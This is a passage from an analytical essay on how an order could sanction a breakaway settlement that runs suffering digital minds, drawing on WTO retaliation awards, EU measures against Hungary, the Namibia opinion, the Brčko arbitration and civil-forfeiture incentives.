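Waiting for a second violation is also hard to defend if the first involved a million minds. The sanction could start higher for a graver breach and still rise with repetition. Rescue shouldn't wait, because its purpose is to help the victims.

### What trade arbitrators allow

The WTO has experience with limiting sanctions. If a member loses a case and doesn't change its law in time, the winner may ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The loser can challenge the amount before arbitrators, who may allow only retaliation "equivalent" to the trade benefits the winner is losing, even though the purpose of retaliation is to induce compliance.

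Three disputes show how far the amounts requested and permitted can differ. They concerned European Union import rules that disadvantaged bananas from Latin America, the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States' blocking of online betting services from Antigua and Barbuda.

| Dispute | Retaliating state | Requested per year | Allowed per year | Share allowed |
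|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | United States | $520 million | $191.4 million | 37% |
| Bananas | Ecuador | $450 million | $201.6 million | 45% |
| Hormones | United States | $202 million | $116.8 million | 58% |
| Hormones | Canada | C$75 million | C$11.3 million | 15% |
| Gambling | Antigua and Barbuda | $3,443 million | $21 million | 0.6% |

*WT/DS27*, the European Commission's summary of the bananas dispute, gives both American figures and the amount Ecuador won. Ecuador's request appears in the WTO's *EC* (2000), the arbitrators' decision on it. Accused states also chose numbers that suited them. According to the WTO decision on Canada's beef, the European side put the harm at no more than C$3.5 million, and the arbitrators allowed about three times that.

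The betting case had the widest gap. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) told the arbitrators that Antigua had lost no more than $0.5 million a year and was asking for nearly four times its national output. Most of the disagreement was about what would have happened if the United States had complied. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its whole online betting market, while a majority of the three arbitrators assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races.

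The adjudicator in the settlement's case would similarly have to decide whether the institute, if it hadn't run the suffering minds, would have abandoned the research or used a slower method that hurt nobody. Its gain from the violation is the whole value of the research if it would have abandoned the work, but only the value of the time saved if it would have used the slower method.

These five decisions aren't a fair sample of trade disputes, since arbitrators see only the amounts that the accused state contests. They still suggest that an accuser shouldn't set the size of its own remedy. The accuser also needs a reason to ask for a realistic amount. One method, which some sports leagues use in salary disputes, is to have each side name a figure and require the adjudicator to choose the more reasonable one, since an extreme request would then probably lose.

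The same financial loss can be much harder for one party to bear than another. Antigua argued that retaliating by restricting American services would mainly hurt itself, because it relied on imports and tourists. The arbitrators accepted this in the WTO's *United States* (2007) decision and let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. The same sum is a heavier burden when the order acts against the settlement. A loss of $21 million is almost nothing to the United States but would have been roughly 2% of Antigua's annual output at the time.

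Retaliation has had mixed results. The European Union reached agreements with the United States and Ecuador on bananas in April 2001, about two years after the American retaliation began. In the betting case, the WTO formally authorised Antigua to retaliate in 2013, and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* lists the dispute as pending. In the hormones dispute, the European Union kept its ban but agreed in 2009 to import more American beef from untreated cattle. Two trading partners can reasonably accept something other than full compliance, but an order shouldn't accept a similar deal from the settlement, because the minds would go on suffering while the order received the compensation.

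The equivalence rule also works better for trade than it would for hidden suffering. A tariff or an import ban is public, so q, the chance of detection in the minimum-sanction formula, is close to 1. A secret program might have a much lower chance of detection, so a sanction equal to the harm might not deter it.

### Hungary's votes and money

The European Union has tried both a severe sanction and a more flexible one against a member state. Article 7 of its main treaty lets the other members suspend a state's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The European Parliament started the first stage against Hungary in September 2018, citing threats to judicial independence, press freedom and minority rights. By the end of 2025, neither Hungary nor any other state had lost its voting rights under Article 7.

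The voting rules explain much of this. A state can lose its vote only after all the other governments agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. For years Hungary and Poland, which both faced proceedings, could promise to protect each other. The threatened punishment was severe but unlikely, and in the formula a low chance of punishment cancels out a large S.

A law that took effect in 2021 lets the EU withhold money if breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. A qualified majority is enough to approve this, so a single allied government can't block it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed suspending 65% of the money in three programmes for Hungary, about €7.5 billion, mainly because of corruption in public contracts. Hungary then made some reforms, and in December national ministers reduced the suspension to 55%, or about €6.3 billion. Ministers could scale this sanction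 to the problem, which is harder to do when the sanction is suspending a country's vote.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had upheld the law earlier that year, ruling that it protects the budget and doesn't punish breaches of the rule of law as such. To protect bystanders, the law still required Hungary's government to pay the people and organisations it had promised the money to. But the ministers also barred new EU grants to the trusts that run many Hungarian universities, so students and researchers lost opportunities because of how the government had organised the trusts.

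Hungary permanently loses the suspended money for a given year if it doesn't meet the conditions within two years. It lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later. An adjudicator should check for such deadlines before calling a suspension reversible.

The sanctions produced some reforms but didn't settle the wider dispute. In December 2022, during the same negotiations, Hungary dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine. In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10.2 billion that it had blocked under other rules, saying that Hungary had strengthened its courts. The release came the day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block Ukraine's path to membership. The Commission denied making a bargain, and the European Parliament sued it in 2024 for releasing the money. The settlement would have no veto to trade,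 but the order might end a sanction in return for something useful to itself, such as cheap computing.

The comparison with a departed group is loose, because Hungary is still a member and receives large payments that the EU can hold back, while the order may pay the settlement nothing. The order could ask for a deposit when the settlement leaves, to be held by a third community. The adjudicator could then take a fine from it without sending anyone to collect. A fixed deposit would also limit the fine.

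### Who says that a remedy must stop

Article 53 specifies when a countermeasure must end but not who decides whether that point has been reached. This mattered in the hormones dispute. The United States and Canada imposed their tariffs in 1999. The European Union changed its law in 2003, claimed that it now complied, and asked them to lift the tariffs. The two countries disputed that claim and kept the tariffs in place. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body held that retaliation could continue until the European Union had fully complied. It didn't decide whether the new law was enough, and told the parties to start another proceeding to settle that question.

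The American tariffs had already expired, though hardly anyone had noticed. Under US law, such tariffs end after four years unless a business that benefits from them asks the government to continue them, and none had asked in time. A company that imported toasted bread from Spain, and had nothing to do with beef, sued for a refund of the tariffs it had paid. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that the tariffs had legally ended in July 2007.

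An expiry date is useful only if somebody checks it, and the enforcer has little reason to check one that limits its own power. The adjudicator should write the end date and the conditions for earlier release into the remedy itself, and the enforcer's software should stop the restriction on that date unless the adjudicator has renewed it. The conditions need to be ones the settlement can prove it has met, such as surrendering certain chips and passing 90 days of inspections. It can't prove that no program anywhere in the settlement suffers.

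If the settlement says it has complied and the enforcer disagrees, the adjudicator should decide, not the enforcer. Inspectors chosen by both sides could report to the adjudicator, which would have perhaps two weeks to rule. If it missed the deadline, any trade suspension would end and the settlement would get its confiscated chips back, but the inspectors could stay until the ruling. A guilty settlement might benefit from the delay, though the inspectors would limit the damage. Rescued minds would stay where they were, because a missed deadline doesn't justify returning them to the people who hurt them.

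## Forced reabsorption

Targeted remedies leave the settlement with its own government, which is a problem if that government is the violator. If the council itself commissioned the suffering minds, and commissions new ones whenever inspectors remove the old ones, the order may decide that it can no longer let the settlement govern itself.

An adjudicator could end the settlement's self-government without returning it to the order's rule, or could do both for a limited time.

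| Option | Who governs the settlement | When it ends | What the order gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary administration | An administrator whom the order or an outside body appoints | On a fixed date, or when the settlement meets certain conditions | Control for a while, if it chose the administrator |
| Transfer to another authority | Another departed group, or a new local government | Perhaps never | Nothing, unless it controls the new authority |
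| Permanent return | The order | Never | Ten data centres and 100,000 taxpayers |

Temporary administration is the mildest option, but it can last longer than planned. In August 2009 Britain suspended the elected government of the Turks and Caicos Islands, one of its Caribbean territories, after an inquiry found signs of systemic corruption among ministers. The British governor was supposed to run the islands for up to two years, but voters couldn't elect a new government until November 2012. The extra time may have been necessary to finish the reforms, but Britain alone decided whether it was. The islands had never left British rule, so this case is closer to India's takeovers of its own states than to the reabsorption of a departed group.

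An administrator can also make lasting changes in a short time. The order's administrator could lease the data centres to the order's companies for 30 years, and the council would still be bound by the leases when it returned. The exit agreement should therefore limit an administrator to decisions that the next council can reverse.

### The case for taking the settlement back

The strongest argument for permanent return combines a broken promise with an emergency:

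1. The settlement may govern itself only because the order let it leave, on condition that it created no minds that suffer.
2. The settlement broke the condition.
3. Anyone who breaks the condition on which they hold a right loses the right.
4. Nothing milder than reabsorption will stop the suffering.
5. The order may therefore take back the government of the settlement.

Unlike the victims, who never agreed to anything, the founders knew the terms and accepted them. The threat of reabsorption may also make leaving possible, because an order that could never withdraw its permission might not let anyone go.

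The second step depends on the evidence and the standard of proof, so we assume here that the adjudicator's finding is correct. The third and fourth steps are separate arguments, and combining them can hide the weaknesses of each. One is that the order has a strong reason to intervene if nothing else will stop a million minds from suffering, which applies even to a community that never promised it anything. The other is that the breach alone forfeits the right, which would allow the order to take over even when one inspector could have stopped the suffering.

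### Whether a breach forfeits the whole right

"On condition that" can mean that a breach ends the whole arrangement, or only that it calls for some remedy. For example, a library lends books on condition that readers return them on time, but it normally fines a late reader rather than banning him for life. The exit agreement should say which meaning applies. If it doesn't, the adjudicator should probably assume that a breach only calls for a remedy, because the order could easily have written the harsher meaning into the agreement and let the founders decide whether to accept it.

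The first step of the argument is also open to dispute. If the order created the settlement's right to govern itself, it could attach conditions to that right. But some people think communities have this right without anyone's permission. On that view, the exit agreement only recognised the right, so the order cannot revoke it. The order could still stop the suffering, because a right to self-government doesn't include a right to torture.

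The argument weakens over time. Forty years after the departure, nearly all the surviving adult founders would be over 60, and most residents would never have lived under the order or agreed to its terms. The exit condition might still bind them, just as people inherit their country's treaties and debts. But it is much harder to say that they are "returning" to the order.

The third step would also apply to the order. Suppose the enforcer keeps a data centre sealed for two months when the agreement allows ten days. If breaking a condition always forfeits the right that depends on it, the order loses its right to enforce the ban on suffering, and the minds lose their protection because of a dispute over a seal. Hardly anyone would accept this result, so some rights and duties have to survive a breach by the other side.

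Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one of two parties to a treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The breach doesn't extinguish the state that committed it. Article 60 also exempts certain provisions of humanitarian treaties from termination or suspension, so that individuals don't lose their protection because a government breached the treaty.

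Under Article 70 of the Convention, ending a treaty normally frees both sides from further duties but preserves the legal situations they created by carrying it out. The settlement's independence might be one of these. If so, and the order responded to suffering minds by ending the exit agreement, the settlement would remain independent and no longer be bound by the ban, which would benefit a violator. The drafters should therefore make the ban survive the end of the agreement. The order would object that the treaty analogy assumes two states, while the settlement became independent only through the agreement it broke.

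Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922 through such an agreement, a treaty with several continuing duties. Members of the Irish parliament had to swear an oath of fidelity to the king, for example, and Britain kept the use of certain ports. From 1932 a new Irish government withheld loan repayments that Ireland had promised Britain in later agreements, and in 1933 it abolished the oath. Britain responded to the missing payments with heavy tariffs on Irish cattle and other goods, but it didn't claim that Ireland had forfeited its independence. In 1938 Ireland paid £10 million to settle the debt, and Britain gave up the ports. Britain could wait six years for a settlement because the dispute was about money and symbols, and nobody was being tortured in the meantime.

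Property law better supports the idea that someone can lose everything they hold because of a breach. A lease may let the landlord take back a building if the tenant breaks a promise. English courts of equity, which developed rules to soften harsh results, can grant relief against forfeiture, which lets the tenant keep the building after remedying the breach.

*Shiloh Spinners v Harding* (1973) concerned an owner who had to maintain fences and support a neighbouring building, or risk losing the property. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that a court may grant relief from forfeiture if the forfeiture clause is mainly meant to secure a result that the court can still achieve in another way. The court should consider how serious and deliberate the breach was, and whether the property is worth far more than the damage. The Lords refused relief here because the breaches were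 deliberate.

An adjudicator could apply the same test to the settlement. A council that honestly thought its brain model felt nothing and has now stopped it would avoid reabsorption, but one that kept secretly rebuilding the program might not. Unlike a landlord who recovers a building, however, an order that wins gets power over 100,000 people who were never its property.

### Whether a group can forfeit what innocent members hold

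Suppose 200 of a settlement's 100,000 people planned the program, ran it or knew about it. Reabsorption would also take self-government away from the other 99,800. A burglar may forfeit his own freedom by choosing to steal, but not his neighbour's. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war and under occupation, bans collective penalties and forbids punishing people for offences they didn't personally commit. A settlement at peace with the order isn't under occupation, but it is hard to justify limiting the principle to wartime.

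A defender of reabsorption could reply that self-government belongs to the group, not to individual residents, just as a company can lose its licence for its directors' misconduct even though this hurts innocent shareholders. But shareholders usually risk only their investment and can sell their shares. A resident of the settlement would lose her vote on its schools, police and taxes, and she may have no other home.

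Another reply is that reabsorption needn't be a punishment. When a court sends a father to prison, his children suffer too, but the court isn't punishing them. This reply is more convincing, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the residents have forfeited anything. If their loss is a side effect of stopping the suffering, the order must keep that loss as small and brief as possible. Stopping the suffering might justify an administrator for two years, but it can't justify ruling the settlement permanently once the danger has passed.

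Some residents may share the blame. Suppose the council held a referendum, and 50,000 of the 80,000 adults voted for the program knowing that the minds would suffer. Those voters would be partly to blame, but the 30,000 opponents and 20,000 children would not. The adjudicator could let the opponents form a separate departed group with their children and some of the data centres. Similarly, subtenants in English law may ask a court to let them stay in a building even if the main tenant has forfeited the lease.

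Splitting the settlement would be difficult if the two sides lived on the same streets, and even harder if they lived on the same computers. Some residents might be digital minds who were happy there. They couldn't move to another community unless someone copied or carried them out, and they would have good reason to fear an order that had just seized the machines they ran on.

### Whether rescue requires rule

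Inspectors can remove suffering minds from a data centre without governing the settlement, just as firefighters can enter a burning house without becoming its owners. Removal works badly if the council rebuilds the minds, but even then the order can limit how long the program runs.

Suppose the council needs R days to rebuild the program after each removal, and inspectors need D days to find it and shut it down again. The program then runs for a share of the time equal to

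D / (D + R)

| Days to rebuild (R) | Days to find and stop it (D) | Share of the time it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 700 | 30 | 4% |
| 700 | 3 | 0.4% |

Permanent inspectors could reduce D, and a limit on chip imports could increase R. With both, the program would run for less than a day and a half in every 300 days. The order could impose both measures while the settlement kept its council, courts and schools.

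If the program contains a million minds, though, even the last row is equivalent to more than 4,000 minds suffering all the time. Reabsorption wouldn't necessarily reduce that figure to zero. Its defenders would say that no one should tolerate this much suffering, but the order has to compare it with what would happen under its own rule. Engineers who resented the takeover could build a hidden data centre, and residents who once reported such things might stop helping the inspectors.

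The case for taking over is much stronger if the council also controls the people the inspectors depend on. It could order the police to delay the inspectors at the door, have the power company falsify its readings, and make it a crime to talk to the inspectors. The figures for D and R would then mean little, because the council could change them.

In that situation the adjudicator could bar the responsible council members from office and hold a new election within 90 days. If the residents elected people who promised to restart the program, the adjudicator could put an administrator in charge of chips, electricity and the police. The residents could still run everything else. The administrator's term should end after a fixed period unless the order proved that more time was needed.

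This doesn't fully answer the objection, because every return to self-government gives the council another chance to harm people. After a third relapse, an adjudicator could reasonably refuse to set an end date but still let residents apply to govern themselves again every few years. To justify permanent reabsorption, the adjudicator would have to show that no future council could be trusted, even one whose members haven't been born yet.

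After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France occupied the western part of Germany, a country whose government had committed some of the worst crimes in history. They let West Germans form a new government in 1949 and ended the occupation in 1955. This shows that even an extremely guilty government can be replaced without permanently ending its people's self-government. But Germany permanently lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, and millions of Germans, including children, had to leave that land. The draft agreement on superintelligence tries to prevent such losses by banning annexation even when it permits military action.

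### Namibia

South West Africa, now Namibia, was a German colony until the First World War. The League of Nations then gave South Africa a mandate to govern it for the benefit of its inhabitants. South Africa instead extended apartheid to the territory. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared that South Africa had broken its obligations. It ended the mandate and made the territory the UN's direct responsibility, but South Africa refused to leave.

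In a 1971 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa's presence was illegal and South Africa had to withdraw. The Court relied on the definition of material breach in Article 60. It also endorsed the principle that a party can't keep the rights it claims from a relationship while failing to meet its own obligations. That principle is close to the third step in the argument for reabsorption.

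But revoking the mandate didn't make the territory the UN's property. The UN's job was to lead it to independence, which it reached in 1990. To protect the inhabitants from the consequences of South Africa's wrong, the Court also said that other states should still recognise things like registered births and marriages.

South Africa complained that the General Assembly, a political body, had in effect acted as a court. The Court rejected the complaint, although it has some force, since the Assembly had ruled on its own accusation. This was less dangerous than it would be for the settlement, because the Assembly's members weren't going to divide up the land.

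The comparison with the settlement is imperfect because South Africa ruled someone else's country, while the council governs a community that chose to leave the order. The Namibians are more like the minds in the data centre. By analogy, a council that made minds suffer could lose all its authority over them, and an outside guardian could look after them until they were able to govern themselves. The council would keep its authority over the settlement's other residents.

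### Brčko

The only modern arbitration that comes close to ordering reabsorption concerns Brčko, a town in north-eastern Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 ended the Bosnian war and divided the country into two largely self-governing entities, the mostly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mostly Serb Republika Srpska (RS).

The negotiators couldn't agree on who should have Brčko. Serb forces had captured the town and driven out its Bosniaks and Croats, and the Federation argued that RS shouldn't benefit from this. RS argued that it needed the area because it connected the two halves of its territory. The negotiators temporarily left the town with RS and asked a tribunal of three arbitrators to decide.

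*The Brčko Final Award of 5 March 1999* (1999), a law journal note, explains that the tribunal's first award, in 1997, drew no boundary and set up an interim system of international supervision. In 1998 the tribunal found that RS had systematically defied the peace agreement in Brčko. The tribunal gave RS until the end of the year to show real improvement and warned that it would otherwise weaken RS's position there. This notice with time to cure put the burden of proof on RS, which had already broken the rules.

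RS failed the test. In its final award, the Arbitral Tribunal (1999) described about 26,000 displaced Serbs living in Brčko, mostly in homes that belonged to Bosniaks and Croats. Local officials encouraged them to stay, and only 142 families had applied to return to the Federation. Bosniaks and Croats had filed an estimated 9,000 applications to return to Brčko, but very few had succeeded. Serb crowds had gathered 12 times in 1998 to oppose the returns, and the police had made no arrests. One shopkeeper who returned gave up after someone threw a grenade into his shop and another grenade destroyed his car.

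The Arbitral Tribunal refused to give the area to the Federation because the Federation had also done too little to help displaced Serbs go home. The accuser's own failings therefore affected the remedy, even though they didn't excuse RS. The tribunal admitted that it might well have transferred the area if Milorad Dodik, whom it considered more cooperative, hadn't become prime minister of RS in early 1998. (Dodik later became the best-known advocate of RS's secession.)

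The tribunal instead created a self-governing district that covered the whole pre-war municipality, including the part that the Federation held. Both entities lost their powers there and had to withdraw their armed forces. Formally, the district belongs to both entities at once, which the tribunal called a condominium. This even increased RS's official share of Bosnian territory. The two entities' arbitrators hadn't signed the award, and no majority was possible, so the presiding arbitrator, the American lawyer Roberts Owen, decided alone under a rule that the parties had agreed to in advance.

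The award also provides for penalties, in paragraphs 65 to 68. If an entity seriously fails to comply, an international Supervisor may devise penalties at his own discretion. The Arbitral Tribunal kept the power to change the award, and could remove the district entirely from the violator's territory and give the other entity exclusive control. This power lasts until the Supervisor certifies that both entities have complied and that the district's institutions work "effectively and apparently permanently". The certification needs the approval of the High Representative, the international official who oversees the peace agreement.

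This penalty is strange because it would fall mostly on people who hadn't broken the award. If RS interfered in the district, the district's residents (about 83,000 in the 2013 census) would lose their self-government to the Federation. The penalty may have deterred both entities, and the tribunal has never imposed it. But residents have lived with the possibility for more than 27 years, because nobody has yet certified that the award has been fully carried out.

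### The "Serbian House"

The threat became topical again after RS's Hospitality Service bought a disused casino in Brčko in 2025 and named it the Serbian House. According to Avaz's *OHR o tzv. "Srpskoj kući" u Brčkom*, a Bosnian news report, RS paid 36 million marks (about €18 million) and moved offices of its government, tax administration and pension fund into the building.

Whether this breaks the award depends largely on what the offices do. Neither entity may exercise governmental authority in the district unless the district's statute allows it. An office that answers questions about pensions may exercise none, while one that assesses taxes might. Kasim Trnka, a professor of constitutional law, takes a stricter view in Avaz's *Trnka*, arguing that the entities have no right to buy land in the district at all and that a branch of RS's government there would violate the award.

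The Office of the High Representative (OHR) initially treated the matter as one for local leaders to resolve. OHR's *Brčko District can resolve the issue of the “Serbian House”* (2026), a statement of 25 February, referred to "persistent rumors" of a violation and asked for the sign to be removed because the name didn't suit a multi-ethnic district. Two days later, local politicians from parties that support a united Bosnia said registering RS as the building's owner had caused serious violations, according to FENA's *Pro-Bosnian bloc in Brčko seeks protection of Arbitration Award over property registration* (2026). FENA's *Bećirović* (2026) reports that on 4 March Denis Bećirović, a member of Bosnia's three-person presidency, took the complaint to the Supervisor, Louis Crishock.

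Crishock replied the next day, exactly 27 years after the final award. In OHR's *Brčko District Supervisor Crishock Insists on Full and Faithful Implementation of Brčko* (2026), he said that only the presiding arbitrator and the tribunal could determine whether anyone had violated the award. He also criticised "sensationalist statements".

He was right to distinguish an accusation from a finding, especially when the possible remedy is so severe. But his statement is hard to reconcile with paragraph 66, which lets the Supervisor impose penalties himself. Unless he has to wait for the tribunal, he would need to decide that non-compliance has happened before punishing it. An exit agreement should avoid this confusion by requiring a finding from a named adjudicator before anyone imposes a penalty.

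In June, speakers at a meeting in Sarajevo said that violations of the award threatened Bosnia's territorial integrity. Federalna's *Krug 99* (2026) reports that one of them, Enes Pašalić, proposed a joint body of politicians and academics from Sarajevo and Brčko to establish the extent of the violations. He pointed out that the district's status could change if an entity disobeyed the award, and warned that if nobody reacted, the entities could end up dividing the district between them. Such a body could collect useful evidence, but most of its members would already believe that RS was guilty.

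Brčko's mayor, Siniša Milić, rejected the charges the next day. He said his accusers were the ones who opposed the award and were probably frustrated at losing political influence, according to Federalna's *Milić* (2026). Even if he was right about their motives, the offices could still be unlawful.

By July the dispute had widened to include an RS port authority on the river Sava. In Slobodna Bosna's *'SB' INTERVJU / OSMAN MULAHALILOVIĆ, ČLAN FORUMA INTELEKTUALACA BRČKO DISTRIKTA* (2026), a local lawyer called both moves part of a strategy and said the Supervisor should have reacted to the casino purchase. The tribunal doesn't appear to have ruled on either matter. Crishock has since become acting High Representative, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*. If he is still Supervisor, he could certify the entities' compliance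 and then approve his own certificate, which would end the tribunal's power to transfer the district.

Brčko is a district within Bosnia and never left it under an exit agreement. Its residents keep their national citizenship and can vote in national elections, and foreign governments have watched over the district since its creation. The settlement might have none of these protections. The threatened transfer would also favour the violator's rival, so the Federation could gain the district by proving that RS had broken the award. The politicians who complained in February and March asked for the award's protection, not for the district. But a similar clause in the exit agreement could give the settlement's ten data centres to whoever accused it of a violation.

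## How the remedy affects the incentive to invent violations

If a successful accuser receives the settlement's data centres, people have a reason to accuse it whether or not it has done anything wrong. An accuser who is considering an invented charge can weigh what she might gain against what she might lose. Let p be the chance that the adjudicator upholds the charge, V what the remedy is worth to her, K the cost of bringing the charge, and F the penalty if it fails. Inventing a violation pays if

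pV − K − (1 − p)F > 0

Suppose the adjudicator upholds one invented charge in five, bringing a charge costs 5 units, and the penalty for failure is 10.

| Remedy | Value to the accuser (V) | Expected result of inventing a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced reabsorption | 100 | 20 − 5 − 8 = +7 |
| Removal of the equipment | 5 | 1 − 5 − 8 = −12 |

The two rows have the same accuser and adjudicator and differ only in the remedy. With these numbers, the accuser gains by inventing a violation if the remedy is worth more than 65 to them.

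The order could keep forced reabsorption and still make this charge unprofitable by raising the penalty above 18.75, or by improving the adjudicator until it upheld fewer than about 14% of invented charges. But if the accuser is also the judge, every invented charge is upheld (p = 1), so the penalty never applies and the expected gain is 95. India's central government was close to being both accuser and judge when it dismissed state governments run by its rivals.

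An adjudicator who demands stronger evidence before ordering reabsorption will uphold fewer invented charges that seek it, so p may fall as V rises. A harsher remedy therefore doesn't always make invention more attractive. Invention can be profitable even when the remedy is mild, because an accuser can gain before the adjudicator decides anything. If a rival computing company earns an extra 15 units while the settlement's data centre is under seal, the company's expected loss of 12 becomes a gain of 3. The order could prevent this by making accusers hand over whatever they earn from an interim measure.

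### Separating the loss from the gain

Small remedies discourage invented charges, but they may also fail to deter violations. If a violation is worth 10 to the settlement and the adjudicator detects only one in ten, the sanction must be at least 100 to deter it. If the accuser receives everything the violator loses, the accuser's gain, V, is also 100, which is enough to make inventing a violation worthwhile. The problem is worst for violations that are hard to detect, such as hidden suffering.

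Decoupling avoids this by separating what the violator loses from what the accuser or enforcer gains. For example, the settlement might lose equipment worth 100, which a third community stores, while the accuser gets nothing. An accuser who invents a charge then loses 13 on average, and the settlement still loses as much as before for a real violation.

The idea comes from research on ordinary lawsuits. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) models people who can take care to avoid harming others, and victims who sue only if the award is larger than their legal costs. Suppose half of the victims sue when the award is 100, and each suit costs the injurer 100 in damages and 10 in legal fees. An injurer then expects to lose 55 per accident. If the court raises the damages the injurer pays to 210 and lowers the award the victim receives until only a quarter of victims sue, the injurer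 still expects to lose 55. Injurers therefore take as much care as before, but there are half as many lawsuits to pay for.

In Polinsky and Che's model, the best award to a victim is close to zero for trivial harms and rises with the harm. If victims always got nothing, nobody would sue and injurers would have no reason to be careful. For very serious harms, the best award is more than the injurer pays in damages, and the government pays the difference. Polinsky and Che noted that awards this large would tempt people to fabricate harms, although every suit in their main model is genuine.

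In the settlement's case, suppose the adjudicator upholds 80% of true charges. With V at zero, even an accuser whose charge is true expects to lose 7, so she may stay silent. The order could pay successful accusers a fixed reward from a public fund. The reward has to be large enough to attract true charges without attracting invented ones.

| Chance that a true charge succeeds | Chance that an invented charge succeeds | Rewards that attract only true charges |
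|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8.75 to 65 |
| 50% | 40% | 20 to 27.5 |
| 50% | 50% | None |

If the adjudicator is accurate, the accuser's reward doesn't have to be set precisely, but no reward works if the adjudicator can't tell true charges from invented ones. The reward should stay the same whatever the remedy, so that the accuser has no reason to exaggerate the harm, as states seem to have done in trade arbitration.

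*Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2002) disputes the case for decoupling because the sums at stake also affect how hard each side fights. Here, a settlement that could lose everything might hire the best lawyers it could find, while an accuser with a small fixed reward might not bother to answer them. A public advocate with a guaranteed budget could argue the charge after the accuser had brought it.

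It is hard to design forced reabsorption so that the order gains nothing from it. The order could give the data centres to a third community and spend the settlement's taxes on the rescued minds, but it would still gain power over 100,000 people. It could give that power to an independent administrator, but then the settlement would not be returning to the order's rule.

### Police who keep what they seize

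American police have worked under coupled incentives for decades. Civil forfeiture lets them take cash, cars or houses they suspect are connected to crime, often without charging the owner. Much of the research comes from opponents, such as the Institute for Justice, a law firm that fights forfeiture in court. Its *Policing for Profit* explains that the proceeds of federal forfeitures went to the US Treasury's general fund until 1984, when Congress gave law enforcement a financial stake in them. In 43 states, police and prosecutors may now keep 50% to 100% of the proceeds, according to the Reason Foundation's *How civil forfeiture targets everyday Americans, not kingpins*. In Kentucky, police keep 85% and prosecutors get the rest.

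Police seem to respond to the money they can gain from forfeiture. The economist Brian Kelly found that a 1% increase in local unemployment was associated with a 9-percentage-point increase in seizures, as reported in Reason's *Asset Forfeiture Funding Has Little Impact on Solving Crimes, Says New Study*. The Institute for Justice's *Financial Incentive* cites a 2024 study in which forfeitures rose when local governments spent more on sports stadium subsidies, which left less money for everything else. In *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police*, Holcomb, Williams and colleagues (2018) studied a federal programme that shares proceeds with local forces and also concluded that financial rewards and legal burdens influence what police do.

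These studies show that police look harder for property to seize when they need money, but not that they invent crimes. *Your car can be guilty, even when you're not* (Rogers, 2026) cites a study of Alabama that found no connected criminal charge against the owner in about a quarter of forfeiture cases. Some of those owners were probably innocent, but others may have been guilty and prosecutors couldn't convict them or didn't pursue them.

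Research on traffic fines offers a better comparison, because it includes officers who don't share the gain. In a 2009 study of speeding stops in Massachusetts, the economists Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann found that local police were more likely to fine drivers in towns that had trouble raising property taxes. State troopers, who worked for the state, showed no such pattern. Drivers who lived further away were also more likely to be fined, perhaps because they were less likely to return to contest it. Most of these drivers had presumably been speeding, so this is evidence of selective enforcement rather than of invented violations. Still, a departed group is in much the same position as an out-of-town driver, since its members don't vote in the order.

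Forfeiture also shows a danger in small remedies, which is that giving up is often cheaper than contesting them. Tuccille (2026), in *Most Civil Forfeiture Victims Never See the Inside of a Courtroom*, reports from the Institute for Justice's latest survey that contesting a simple case costs about $3,300, while the median cash forfeiture across 24 states is $1,678. In a large sample of Indiana cases, a judge decided only 4%.

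If the accused doesn't contest a charge, p can be close to 1 even without good evidence. Suppose the enforcer routinely brings small charges at a cost of 1 unit each, and wins 95% of them because the accused groups can't afford to fight. A remedy worth only 5 to it then yields a profit of 4.75 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.25 per invented charge. The order should therefore pay for the defence even when the remedy is mild. Colorado adopted a similar reform in June 2026. According to Reason's *Colorado Becomes Second State To Create Right to an Attorney* (2026), owners who can't afford a lawyer now get one, and courts must pause forfeiture cases until there is a conviction in a related criminal case. Forfeitures fund the lawyers, so the defence fund will run low if police seize less.

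Other places have moved in the opposite direction. Reason's *Miami sheriff hired a private law firm to pursue—and profit from—asset forfeiture* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives the prosecuting lawyers a stake as well. Someone also has to check that agencies follow the rules about where the money goes. The Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting's *Kentucky police, sheriffs struggle to follow asset forfeiture reporting law* (2026) found that nearly 24% of the state's agencies hadn't reported their seizures as the law requires.

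Profit can also make honest punishment less effective. In a laboratory experiment published in 2013, the economist Erte Xiao found that when people knew punishers could make money by punishing, they stopped treating punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment then did much less to change behaviour. If the order kept the data centres it confiscated, other departed groups might see a correct finding as theft and learn nothing about what the condition forbids.

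### When severe punishment weakens testimony

The problems with severe remedies discussed so far arise because somebody gains from the remedy. A severe remedy can also make accusations less informative when no accuser receives anything. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a potential offender, such as a manager, who has two opportunities to commit an offence, each in front of a different witness. There is no physical evidence. Witnesses want to see offenders punished, but some also have grudges, and anyone whose accusation fails suffers retaliation. The judge pools the charges, convicting if she is sure enough that the manager committed at least one offence, even if she can't tell which.

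When the punishment is very large compared with the gain from an offence, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse the manager, and not always then. If one accusation were sometimes enough, two would always be enough, and the manager would never take the risk. But if managers never offended, the judge would have no reason to convict anyone.
2. Because a single accusation can't convict him, the manager limits himself to one offence at most.
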